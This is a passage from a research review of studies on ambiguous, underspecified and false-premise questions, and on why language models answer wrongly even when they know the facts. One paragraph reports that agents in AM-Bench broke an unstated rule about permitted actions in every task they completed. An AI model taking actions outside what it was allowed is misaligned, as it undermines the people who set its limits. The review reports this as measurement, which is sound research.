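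An overlapping team later tested rewriting directly in *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite questions from the same 13 datasets to resolve vague references, using only what was in the question. Average accuracy fell from 68.1% without rewriting to 66.1%, and rewriting to add detail reduced it to 61.9%. These results show that making every question look more specific is no remedy. They don't show that missing details are harmless, because a rewriter that doesn't know what the user meant can't restore them. Rewriting may also damage questions that were already clear.

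### Rewriting questions with the answer in view

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) gave the rewriter more information. They first had a small language model classify questions from four datasets as fully specified or underspecified. The underspecified category includes ambiguous questions and those that leave a standard unstated, such as what "richest" means. The underspecified share ranged from 16% in TriviaQA to 53% in FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. The published version's abstract gives the top of the range as over 60%.

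These shares are rough, since the classifier was only 71% and 77% accurate on two test sets. It also seems to mark some clearly worded questions as underspecified because they are hard. One such question, from FRAMES, asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. Working out the answer takes several steps, but the composer is clearly Franz Liszt.

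GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions. Each model received the original question, the classifier's reasoning and the answer from the key, and had to keep the question's core intent while making that answer indisputably right. The other model then answered the rewritten question. The table gives an automatic score for agreement with the answer key, before and after rewriting.

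| Dataset | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0% → 73.4% | 54.9% → 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 42.2% → 61.3% | 45.3% → 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% → 92.8% | 84.3% → 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% → 51.5% | 42.0% → 54.6% |

Every score in the table rose, by between 3 and 24 percentage points. On a second measure, based on shared words, Gemini's TriviaQA score fell from 76.0% to 74.4%. Harder topics can't explain the gains, since each question is compared with itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from underspecified questions rather than the models' limits.

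Some of the paper's examples support this. Asked which month came second in the Roman calendar, GPT-4o answered February, but the key listed April. Both can be right, because the early Roman calendar began in March and the later one in January. When the rewrite specified the early calendar, GPT-4o answered April. Similarly, on the question in the paper's title, GPT-4o named Leicester City as the richest club in "the championship", while the key listed Manchester City. But the Championship is England's second division, and Manchester City plays in the division above. The rewriter changed the question to fit the key by asking about the Premier League instead, and GPT-4o then gave the expected answer.

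Other rewrites made the question easier. One question asked what "colloquial umbrella" Rutgers and many Ivy League universities fall under (the expected answer was "colonial colleges"). The rewrite added that they were founded "during the colonial period", which gives away half the answer. Another question asked who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in U.S. history. GPT-4o rejected this true premise, apparently because it assumed a later attack, and replied that there was no such king because Siam had become Thailand in 1939. The rewriter did the hardest step by naming the attack, the Bath School bombing of 1927, so GPT-4o then identified the king correctly.

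Huang and colleagues call their experiment an upper bound because the rewriters saw the answers. In seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, the rewritten questions also shared significantly more words with the answers than the originals. The gains therefore reflect a mix of clearer wording, added facts, fewer reasoning steps and a closer fit to the answer key, and the scores don't separate these effects.

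GPT-4o still scored only 51.5% on the rewritten FRAMES questions, although the classifier judged 84% of those rewrites to be fully specified. Unclear wording therefore can't easily explain all the remaining errors.

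## Removing the subject from 142 factual questions

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each in full and again without its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Without the subject, a larger share of the models' answers were wrong, but the models also answered less often, and the total number of wrong answers didn't rise.

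### Each question as its own comparison

Seventy-eight of the questions covered general knowledge, mostly trivia, and the other 64 came from specialist sources such as clinical exams and TruthfulQA. The models were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, all of which anyone can download. Each model received every question once in each form, giving 710 replies per form. Two of the researchers scored the replies, using the same answer key for both forms.

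Pairing each shortened question with its full version removes the differences in difficulty that Watson and colleagues could not rule out. Geronimo's tribe is as obscure in the short question as in the full one, so if a model gets only the full question right, the obscurity of the fact can't be the reason. However, some shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer while others hardly narrowed it down, so the results average over mild and severe losses of information.

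Sadi and colleagues pre-registered the study by publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, though they list nine departures from the plan. Their registered hypothesis about wording is less useful than the paired comparison because it compares shortened specialist questions (67.2% wrong) with full general ones (28.9% wrong), which differ in both topic and wording.

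The experiment has no condition designed to test false premises. The phrase "this chief" presupposes that the listener knows which chief the speaker means, but it contains no false claim about any chief. A few of the 34 questions from TruthfulQA may have false premises, as that test's question about the 2032 election does, but Sadi and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

### Fewer right answers, but not more wrong ones

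The five models answered 98.3% of the full questions (their coverage), and 39.1% of those answers were wrong (their selective risk). When the subject was removed, they asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, so coverage fell to 66.3%, and selective risk rose to 52.0%. The rate of asking or declining was similar across models (31.7% to 35.9%), but the rise in selective risk ranged from 2.8 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super to 18.3 for Gemma 3 27B.

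Selective risk ignores every question that a model didn't answer. Multiplying it by coverage gives the share of all prompts that led to a wrong answer:

Full question: 698/710 × 273/698 = 273/710 = 38.5%

Subject removed: 471/710 × 245/471 = 245/710 = 34.5%

| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
| Wrong answer | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
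| No answer | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |

Leaving out the subject made a user slightly less likely to get a wrong answer, but only about half as likely to get a right one.

### What happened to each answer

The paired results show why the number of wrong answers stayed low. The models answered both forms of the question in 469 pairs. In 97 of these, they answered the full question correctly and the shortened one incorrectly, and in 20 they did the reverse. The remaining counts can be found by subtraction, to within one reply.

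| Reply to the full question | Right without the subject | Wrong without the subject | No answer without the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (425) | 205 | 97 | 123 |
| Wrong (273) | 20 | 147 | 106 |
| No answer (12) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Removing the subject created at least 97 new errors. But in about 106 other cases, the model got the full question wrong and withheld an answer to the shortened one, which more than made up for the new errors.

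The error rates of 39.1% and 52.0% are not strictly comparable because they cover different sets of questions. When the models did not answer the shortened question, about 46% of their answers to the full one had been wrong, compared with about 36% in the 469 pairs where they answered both forms. The questions they answered in both forms were therefore easier for them, and the 13-point gap understates the effect of removing the subject. Within those pairs, the error rate rises by 16 points, from about 36% to 52%.

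*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-5-mini had to work out which item a description referred to. For the descriptions where it asked for clarification, it was right only 71% of the time when it had to answer without asking, compared with 91% overall.

Sadi and colleagues report an odds ratio for the missing subject of 1.69 when they pool all the answers, and of 4.12 when they use a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between models. Both can be correct because the questions vary widely in difficulty. Even a ratio of 4.12 adds only a few percentage points of risk on questions that the models almost always get right or wrong, so the average risk rises much less than the larger ratio suggests.

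### Errors that were there already

Even in these pairs, the 36% error rate on full questions is more than twice the 16-point rise due to the missing subject. About 147 of the 244 wrong guesses, or 60%, were on questions that the same model also got wrong with the subject included, so the missing subject was not needed to produce an error. The other 97 count as input-induced because the errors disappear when the subject is restored. A few of these may be chance, since 20 answers changed in the opposite direction and removing the subject should rarely help. The 147 may be capability-induced, but two wordings of each question are too few to establish that.

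Fourteen of the "full" questions were also incomplete. They were exam questions with phrases such as "Which of the following", but the models never saw the answer options. These 14 account for about 56 of the 273 wrong answers to full questions. When they are excluded, removing the subject raises selective risk from 34.1% to 48.8% but barely changes the number of wrong answers, which is about 217 of 640 with the subject and 215 without it.

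### Scoring a question with no single answer

The shared answer key makes the comparison possible, but it also makes a "wrong" answer to a shortened question hard to interpret. If the original question was about Geronimo, who was an Apache, a model that answers "Lakota" gets no credit, although Sitting Bull was a Lakota chief. There is a case for counting "Lakota" as an error because it would mislead a user who meant Geronimo, but it doesn't show that the model has any fact wrong. Answering "Apache" doesn't show that the model understood the question either, since it may have guessed correctly or seen the original quiz question in training.

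Full questions can have the same problem. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* includes an example from TriviaQA, the quiz collection that supplied 59 of the 142 questions here. The example asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". The only accepted answer is Felix Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong for answering Richard Wagner, who wrote the music known by the second title.

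Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, measured how much the scoring matters. They used 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, 58.5% of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous question, they picked one reading at random as the one the user meant. They scored the models' answers to the original question against that reading alone and against every listed reading. They also tried rewriting the question to specify the chosen reading.

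| Model | Original question, intended reading only | Clarified question, intended reading only | Original question, any listed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 75.6% |

About two in five of Gemini's answers that failed the strict scoring were right under another reading of the question. Clarifying the question raised Gemini's score by nearly 10 points. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by less than 1 point, which Baan and colleagues attribute to a lack of factual knowledge. The more generous scoring wouldn't work for "Of which tribe was this chief?", because almost any tribe would be a right answer.

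### The audit behind the 33.7%

Sadi and colleagues almost missed the clarification requests. Their scoring rules counted a reply that only asked for the missing information as an abstention, but the raters had labelled many such replies incorrect and a few correct. The two raters had agreed on 92.5% of the factual replies they both scored, but this didn't reveal the mistake because both had marked all 19 pure clarification requests in that sample incorrect.

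With help from an AI system, the researchers reviewed the 468 factual replies that contained language suggesting a clarification request or a refusal. They recoded 247 as abstentions, 238 of them replies to shortened questions. The only other abstention on a shortened question, which brought the total to 239, was an empty reply from a model that had reached its length limit. The finding that models asked or declined a third of the time therefore depends entirely on this review. Under the original labels, selective risk without the subject would have been up to 68% instead of 52%, and the number of wrong answers would have appeared to rise steeply. Sadi and colleagues published every changed label so others can check them.

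The 33.7% also leaves out replies that both asked a question and offered an answer, since the rules count these as answers. The raters could tell from the wording which form a question was in, and they both scored only 600 of the study's 5,620 replies, most of which belonged to separate tests on opinions and on the user's identity. Each model ran only once per prompt, with its reasoning turned off or set to the lowest level, so the results may not hold for the same models at higher reasoning settings.

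### Guesses that don't sound like guesses

A guess does less harm if the user can tell it is a guess. Sadi and colleagues checked whether the models hedged their answers with phrases such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also hedged more of their correct answers to shortened questions (16.4%, compared with 8.2% for full ones), so a hedge was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong.

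Across both forms, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%). But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a user who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted most of the errors. The raters at first agreed poorly on what counted as a hedge and reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

A more useful warning would name the assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, Apache." An automatic search found that only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%) named the assumed subject or pointed out the missing context before answering. The search could have missed unusual phrasings, and it didn't count warnings that came after the answer.

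### Who is at fault when a model guesses

The user left out the subject and could put it back. But people who know whom they mean easily overlook that they haven't said so, while anyone without that context can see that the subject is missing. Whether a model is also at fault depends on whether it could have noticed the omission.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that whether a model should ask for clarification depends on what information it has. They propose that a model should abstain if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask if it has two or more. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. By this rule, naming one actor without asking is a mistake if the model has information about both films, but not if it has information about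 only one.

A lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for errors on the shortened questions. A reader can see that "this chief" doesn't identify anyone without knowing any Native American history. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this purely linguistic ambiguity, which a model could detect without knowing any of the answers.

Older models often couldn't detect ambiguity. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked models whether questions were ambiguous in *CLAMBER*, an early benchmark of about 12,000 questions. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT was right 54% of the time on average. On questions with unclear pronouns, such as "When did he land on the moon?", it scored 51% when given two worked examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

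Later models were better at recognising ambiguity but seldom acted on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of ambiguous questions ambiguous when asked to judge them, but requested clarification on only 0.3% when asked to answer them. However, it also called 51.8% of unambiguous questions ambiguous, so requesting clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would often have bothered users unnecessarily. Claude 3.5 Haiku requested clarification most often, but at similar rates for ambiguous questions (4.9%) and unambiguous ones (5.4%).

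The models in Sadi and colleagues' experiment held back far more often, on a third of the shortened questions. This could reflect progress, since they are newer, but a missing subject is also much easier to notice than a second film of the same name. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged questions and hedges, so the rate might have been higher with different instructions. Sadi and colleagues note that the guessing fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that accuracy-only scoring rewards guesses. But this experiment didn't vary the models' training or scoring, so it can't test that argument.

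The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or unstated. Each model ran in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions. On average, the models asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Some of the blame for a guess may therefore lie with whoever built the product rather than with the user or the model.

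Some of the blame in those tasks lay with the instructions. When the researchers left out a rule about what the model was allowed to do, the models completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rule in every task they completed. An omitted rule, unlike "this chief", gives no sign that anything is missing, so a model can hardly be faulted for not asking about it.

*CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which it did before answering 85.6% of underspecified instructions. It chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. But a model that asks more often doesn't necessarily succeed more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in too many other ways for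 this to show that the extra questions did harm.

Asking for the missing subject can recover right answers, but it can't prevent the errors that models make on clear questions. If the five models had asked every time and users had always supplied the subject, the models would have been answering the full questions. On those, they gave 425 right answers and 273 wrong ones, compared with 226 right and 245 wrong when the subject was missing.

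## Facts a model knew and false premises it accepted

We can't tell from Sadi and colleagues' experiment whether the models lacked the facts they needed to answer correctly or had them and failed to use them. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by writing false-premise questions only about facts that the same model had already stated correctly. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are now old models. Each model failed more than half the time to correct a premise that contradicted a fact it had just stated.

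### From a known fact to a false premise

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that splits each fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In the Einstein example, the subject is Einstein, the relation is "was awarded" and the object is the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. Yuan and colleagues built their questions in three steps:

1. They gave the model the subject and the relation, asked for the object, and kept the fact only if the right object appeared in the answer.
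2. They replaced the object with a wrong one, such as the 1920 prize.
3. They put the false version into a fixed question template, for example one asking why the person received the prize.

Each model had its own set of questions, because different models had learned different facts. The 13B model's set covered 1,001 film release years and 457 facts about prizes. Four templates per fact gave 4,004 film questions and 1,828 prize questions.

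The 13B model scored 24.3% on the false-premise questions about the films. It scored 100% when asked directly about the same films, but only because the first step had removed every fact it got wrong.

| Film question | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the film X released in (wrong year)? | 78.9% | 52.1% |
| What was the film X released in (wrong year) describing about? | 41.5% | 42.1% |
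| What was the (wrong year) film X about? | 41.7% | 2.3% |
| Who are the main characters in the (wrong year) film X? | 24.1% | 0.8% |
| Average | 46.5% | 24.3% |

The averages on prizes were even lower, at 14.4% for the 7B model and 4.8% for the 13B model. The larger model did worse on both sets, even though each model was tested only on facts it could state.

The two middle templates ask for the same thing and contain the same wrong years. The 13B model gave the true year for 42% of the films when the question said "released in", but for only 2% when the year was an adjective before "film". The 7B model showed no such difference. So wording can matter a lot even when both versions are clear. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* that newer reasoning models are still sensitive to how strongly a user expresses a false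 claim.

### Why ambiguity and ignorance don't explain the gap

Each film question names one film, one year and one thing the user wants to know. A few may still have been ambiguous, because some films share a title. For example, if the original fact was that *King Kong* came out in 1933, changing the year to 2005 produces a valid question about the remake. Yuan and colleagues describe no check for this. But shared titles would have to affect most of the 1,001 films to explain a fall from 100% to 24.3%.

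A few facts probably also entered the set through lucky guesses, since each needed only one right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three later models each question six times. Of the questions a model got right at least once, it got about 95% right all six times on TriviaQA and about 87% on Natural Questions.

The film questions are a better test than the prize questions because they make ignorance easier to rule out. A film has one release year, so a model that has the right year has the information to reject any other. But a person can win several prizes, as Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. A model that can name one of a scientist's prizes may have no information about whether the scientist also won another. Some of the errors on prizes could therefore come from ignorance, which may be one reason the scores were so low.

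The scoring may also exaggerate the failure. Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the true object. A model got no credit if it listed the right characters for a film without mentioning the year, or if it rejected the false year without giving the true one. The 0.8% in the table therefore means that the 13B model almost never gave the true year when asked about characters, not that it invented characters 99% of the time.

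The direct questions asked for the year and the false-premise questions asked for something else, so part of the gap may reflect what the user requested. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test of the model Minerva-7B that removes this difference. The test combined each of 25 facts with five ways of asserting a falsehood, and every prompt ended by asking for the name that the falsehood got wrong. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. Its results still differed significantly between ways of asserting the falsehood when the fact, the final question and the invitation to correct were held constant.

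### How a wrong year disturbs recall

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the place inside Llama 2 where the right answer gets lost. A language model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of layers:

x<sub>l</sub> = x<sub>l−1</sub> + a<sub>l</sub> + m<sub>l</sub>

Here x<sub>l</sub> is the list for a token after layer l. The term a<sub>l</sub> comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term m<sub>l</sub> comes from a feed-forward network, where researchers think models store much of their factual knowledge. Attention in each layer consists of separate units called heads, each of which gives its own weights to the earlier tokens.

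To find out what happens to the stored fact, the researchers followed each false-premise question with a sentence that began "According to my knowledge" and left a blank for the model to fill with the true object. For each layer, they estimated how strongly the prediction depended on attention to the subject, to the false object and to the rest of the question.

In the early layers, the false object had the most influence, and more so for questions the model got wrong. In the middle layers, the subject became more important, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the model countering the disturbance by checking the fact. In the late layers, the false object again had the most influence.

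They measured the influence of each head by running the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original question. The researchers record the output of every head and the score that the model assigns to the answer in the blank.
2. In the masked run, "XX" replaces the false year, and the researchers record the heads' outputs again.
3. In the replaced run, the model processes the original question, but one head gets its output from the masked run. All the other heads keep their outputs from the clean run.

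The head's influence is the score in the replaced run minus the score in the clean run. If the true year scores 12 in the clean run and 15 in the replaced run, the head's influence is 3, so the true year became more likely once this head carried no information about the false year. Because the other heads can't change in response, the method measures only the head's direct effect. It also misses effects that depend on several heads together, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

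A few attention heads had far more influence than the rest, and most of them were in the first half of the 7B model's layers. Yuan and colleagues call them "false premise heads" and suggest that they focus on nearby words and fail to connect the false year with the subject. The evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from the attention patterns of two heads in two examples. There is stronger evidence that the heads matter, since the researchers also tested what happens without them.

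### Limiting about 1% of the heads

For this test, they zeroed the output of the most influential heads at the false object's tokens and changed nothing else.

| Questions | Model | Heads limited | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 7B | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Films | 13B | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| Prizes | 7B | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Prizes | 13B | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

Yuan and colleagues say in their abstract that limiting about 1% of the heads improved performance by nearly 20%, which matches the smallest of these four gains in percentage points. Limiting randomly chosen heads did not help and left the film scores at 46.2% and 23.9%, so the improvement depends on which heads the researchers pick.

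Silencing these heads at the false year made the right year appear in many more answers, without adding facts to the models or changing the question. This is good evidence that the models had the facts and that the false object interfered with their use. It doesn't show that the models had begun to check premises, because silencing the heads partly hides the false year from the rest of the model, much as writing "XX" in its place in the question would.

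The technique also works only if someone must first specify which words are false, and a user who knew that could correct the question instead. Yuan and colleagues don't report what happens to questions with true premises, where the same change might damage good answers. On prizes, an existing method that shifts the 13B model's internal state as a whole reached 23.6%, almost the same as limiting the heads, which suggests there is more than one way to recover the fact.

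The heads transferred well between topics in the 7B model. Those identified with prize questions raised its film scores to about 77%, almost as high as heads identified with film questions did. Transfer was less consistent in the 13B model, whose average film score ranged from 38% to 63% depending on which prize template the researchers had used to find the heads. With heads from one template, the model still scored below 3% on the two hardest film questions.

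Even good transfer here covers a narrow range, because all the questions concern a film's year or a person's prize. False premises on Reddit more often involve a wrong idea about how something works. These experiments don't show that the same heads are responsible when someone asks how power plants store current.

### The same test with pictures

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the idea on models that process images as well as text. The researchers showed three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, pictures of objects and asked how many there were. They kept only the pictures that a model counted correctly, then asked that model to describe more objects than the picture contained, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three.

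The design resembles that of Yuan and colleagues, but the model gets the correcting fact from the picture instead of from its training. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the false one in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more than four, they accepted it in up to 80–90% of cases. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture that showed nine.

The researchers looked for attention heads whose removal led the models to give the true count. They replaced the output of the most effective heads with an average value, using three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models.

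| Model | False count accepted, before | With random heads removed | With chosen heads removed | True count given, before | With chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Unlike Yuan and colleagues, these researchers checked for side effects. Accuracy on the plain counting question fell by less than one percentage point in Janus-Pro and rose in the other two models. Scores on three other tests changed little. The same heads also affected how the models responded to false claims about colour, such as a request to describe a purple banana when the banana is yellow. Removing the heads cut acceptance of the wrong colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

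Many of the most effective heads were in the earliest layers, which fits the account of Llama 2. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but use the same underlying language model, and they had five of their ten most effective heads in common, so the tendency to copy the false number probably comes from the language model. But the researchers found no consistent attention pattern that would explain what the heads do, and removing them changed the three models' answers in different ways. Qwen2-VL, for instance, became more likely to repeat the format of the prompt while correcting the number.

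A model can evidently attend to the object that disproves a premise and still accept the premise, so a failure to look at the evidence may not be the whole problem. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about an absent object that resembles one in the picture. In 50 matched pairs of cases, models that followed the false premise still attended to the real object. Their attention to it per token was 93% of the level in the comparison condition while they reasoned, and 17% above that level while they answered.

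### Later evidence from text models

The closest studies of newer text models are relevant to parts of Yuan and colleagues' experiment but don't repeat it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The user states a false claim with a verb such as "believe", then asks the model whether the user believes it. All ten models gave the false claim a larger share of attention when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. This supports the view that attention to a falsehood is associated with error. However, the right answer in this task depends on the user's state of mind and not only on the fact, and the researchers measured attention without changing it.

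Two studies revisited earlier work on prompts that state something false and then leave the model to complete the same statement. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that some attention heads promote the true completion and others the copied one, but warns that adjusting them may not work in general. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found that the benefit depends on the prompt's wording. In GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, adjusting two heads raised the share of true completions from 5% to 46% when the prompt began with "Redefine", but only from 2% to 31% when it began with "Review". Putting the "Redefine" prompt into a question-and-answer format raised the share to 50% without any adjustment, about as much as adjusting the heads did.

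For hallucinations in general, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports that right and wrong answers differ most in the middle layers, across many heads, and that no head position was useful in all three model families tested. The lack of overlap is unsurprising, because separately trained models need not develop the same function in the same place. But the spread across many heads suggests that a handful of early heads explain at most the errors that copy a falsehood from the prompt.

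### Whether the model is unsure when it goes along

If a model is less certain when it accepts a false premise, software could use the uncertainty as a warning. Yuan and colleagues generated several answers to each film question and calculated three measures of uncertainty. The best measure predicted the 13B model's errors with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

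That figure is less impressive than it looks, because calculating the measure requires already knowing which answers are correct. The measure treats all the correct answers to a question as one group and each incorrect answer as a separate group, so a question that produces many wrong answers will naturally get a different score from one that produces few. The two measures that used only word probabilities did much worse.

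The warning sign also seems weaker outside the templates. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a test of five models on the Reddit questions that Yu and colleagues collected. Measures of confidence in the answer distinguished false-premise questions from sound ones with an AUC of only 0.50–0.58. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal states reached 0.69–0.78, compared with 0.59 for one that used only the words in the question. So the models' internal states contain some information about false premises that the confidence measures do not capture. However, Yuan and colleagues tried to predict which false-premise questions would produce an error, not which questions had a false premise. The later test also did not establish that the models had the facts needed to correct the Reddit users.

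A model's confidence before it sees the false claim may be more informative. In the counting experiment, the models accepted false counts most often for pictures with more than four objects. They were also less certain of the number in these pictures, even when they got it right. Across individual pictures, the correlation between confidence and acceptance was moderate for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37) but weak for LLaVA-OneVision (0.1).

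### Errors despite knowledge on ordinary questions

False premises are only one way to make a model get a known fact wrong. In their 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues asked again, in four settings, about the facts that had passed their six-attempt test. *HACK* uses the same test and adds prompts closer to ordinary use. Both studies cover Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the table gives the range across the three models.

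| Setting | What the prompt contains | Errors on known TriviaQA facts | Errors on known Natural Questions facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | An ordinary request for help, or careful instructions | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A request in the voice of a particular character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | A story about a weak student who needs only half marks, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
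| Snowballing | Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test. When the prompt asked for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox. Nothing in that prompt was false or unclear, so a model that knows a fact can still get it wrong without either problem. The instruction may not have caused the error, because the new prompt also had only one solved example, while the knowledge test had three.

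The falsehoods in the snowballing prompts are about facts other than the one in question. These prompts roughly doubled or tripled the error rate in most cases, but even the highest rate, 23.5%, is far below the 76% of film questions on which Llama 2 13B didn't give the true year. The comparison is rough because the models and the scoring differ, but it fits the idea that a falsehood about the fact in question does more harm than falsehoods about other facts.

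On ordinary questions, models err much more often because they lack a fact than despite knowing it. In six attempts at each question, Llama 3.1 8B never gave the expected answer to 7,356 TriviaQA questions. In the truthful setting, it made about 840 errors on facts it knew. If it also got all 7,356 of the other questions wrong, errors despite knowledge made up about 10% of the total. The same calculation gives about 5% for Natural Questions. These shares are probably too low, because an answer that fits another reading of an ambiguous question counts as ignorance here. Yuan and colleagues' questions can't provide a comparable share for false premises, because the set excludes every fact the model lacked.

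Models that have learned the same facts mostly err on different questions. If a question's wording were enough to cause an error despite this knowledge, they should err on the same ones. Simhi and colleagues took the facts that two models had both learned and counted the questions on which at least one of them erred. Both erred on only 9–16% of these questions. That is somewhat more than the 2–8% expected if the errors were independent, so some questions do seem riskier than others. But most of these errors depend on a particular combination of model and prompt.

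### Different remedies for the two kinds of error

In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps with only one kind of error. They put an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" before each prompt. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts the model knew, depending on the model and the setting, but only 1–3% of the errors on facts it didn't know.

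In *HACK*, they tried to confirm the distinction by steering, which changes a model's internal state while it works:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Steering pushes the original state, E, in the direction from H, the average state for hallucinated answers, to F, the average state for correct ones. The number α sets the strength of the push. Steering adds no facts about the question, so it should help only where the model already has them. It corrected 13–21% of the errors made when the model had the facts and 5–7% of those made when it lacked them.

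Part of this contrast comes from how the questions were selected. Every error despite knowledge concerns a question that the model got right six times under one prompt and wrong under another. Almost any further change is likely to restore some of those right answers, while questions that the model never got right had no such answer to restore. The results are still useful because they show that the six-attempt test predicts which errors a developer can hope to fix without giving the model new information.

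Errors that a model makes despite knowing the correct answer are recoverable, but they are still hard to catch. On average, 9–43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These high-certainty errors also appeared in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Software that makes a model abstain only when it is unsure would miss them.

### What counts as knowing

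A critic could object that "error despite knowledge" just means a wrong answer under one prompt and a right answer under another, so whether the model "knew" the fact depends on which prompt the researchers chose as the test. If they required a right answer under every wording, no error would count as an error despite knowledge, because any error would show that the model didn't know the fact.

The choice of test affects which facts a model is counted as knowing. Simhi and colleagues gave models three solved examples, limited answers to five tokens and accepted only exact matches with the answer key. When they checked 40 supposed hallucinations by hand, one was essentially correct. They also acknowledge evidence that a model can hold a fact internally but consistently fail to produce it, in which case their test counts the fact as unknown. Yuan and colleagues used an easier test, which required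 only one answer containing the right object. A stricter test would have left them with fewer film questions and perhaps a higher score on those that remained.

The objection is correct that these tests measure what a model can do and don't reveal a hidden store of facts, but that doesn't make the two kinds of error the same. In *HACK*, models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to only 3–5% of questions. Classifiers that used the models' internal states also distinguished between correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors of ignorance. Their accuracy was about 50% in the milder settings and 60–70% with snowballing, compared with 33% for guessing. That is far from reliable, but better than one would expect if the labels were arbitrary.

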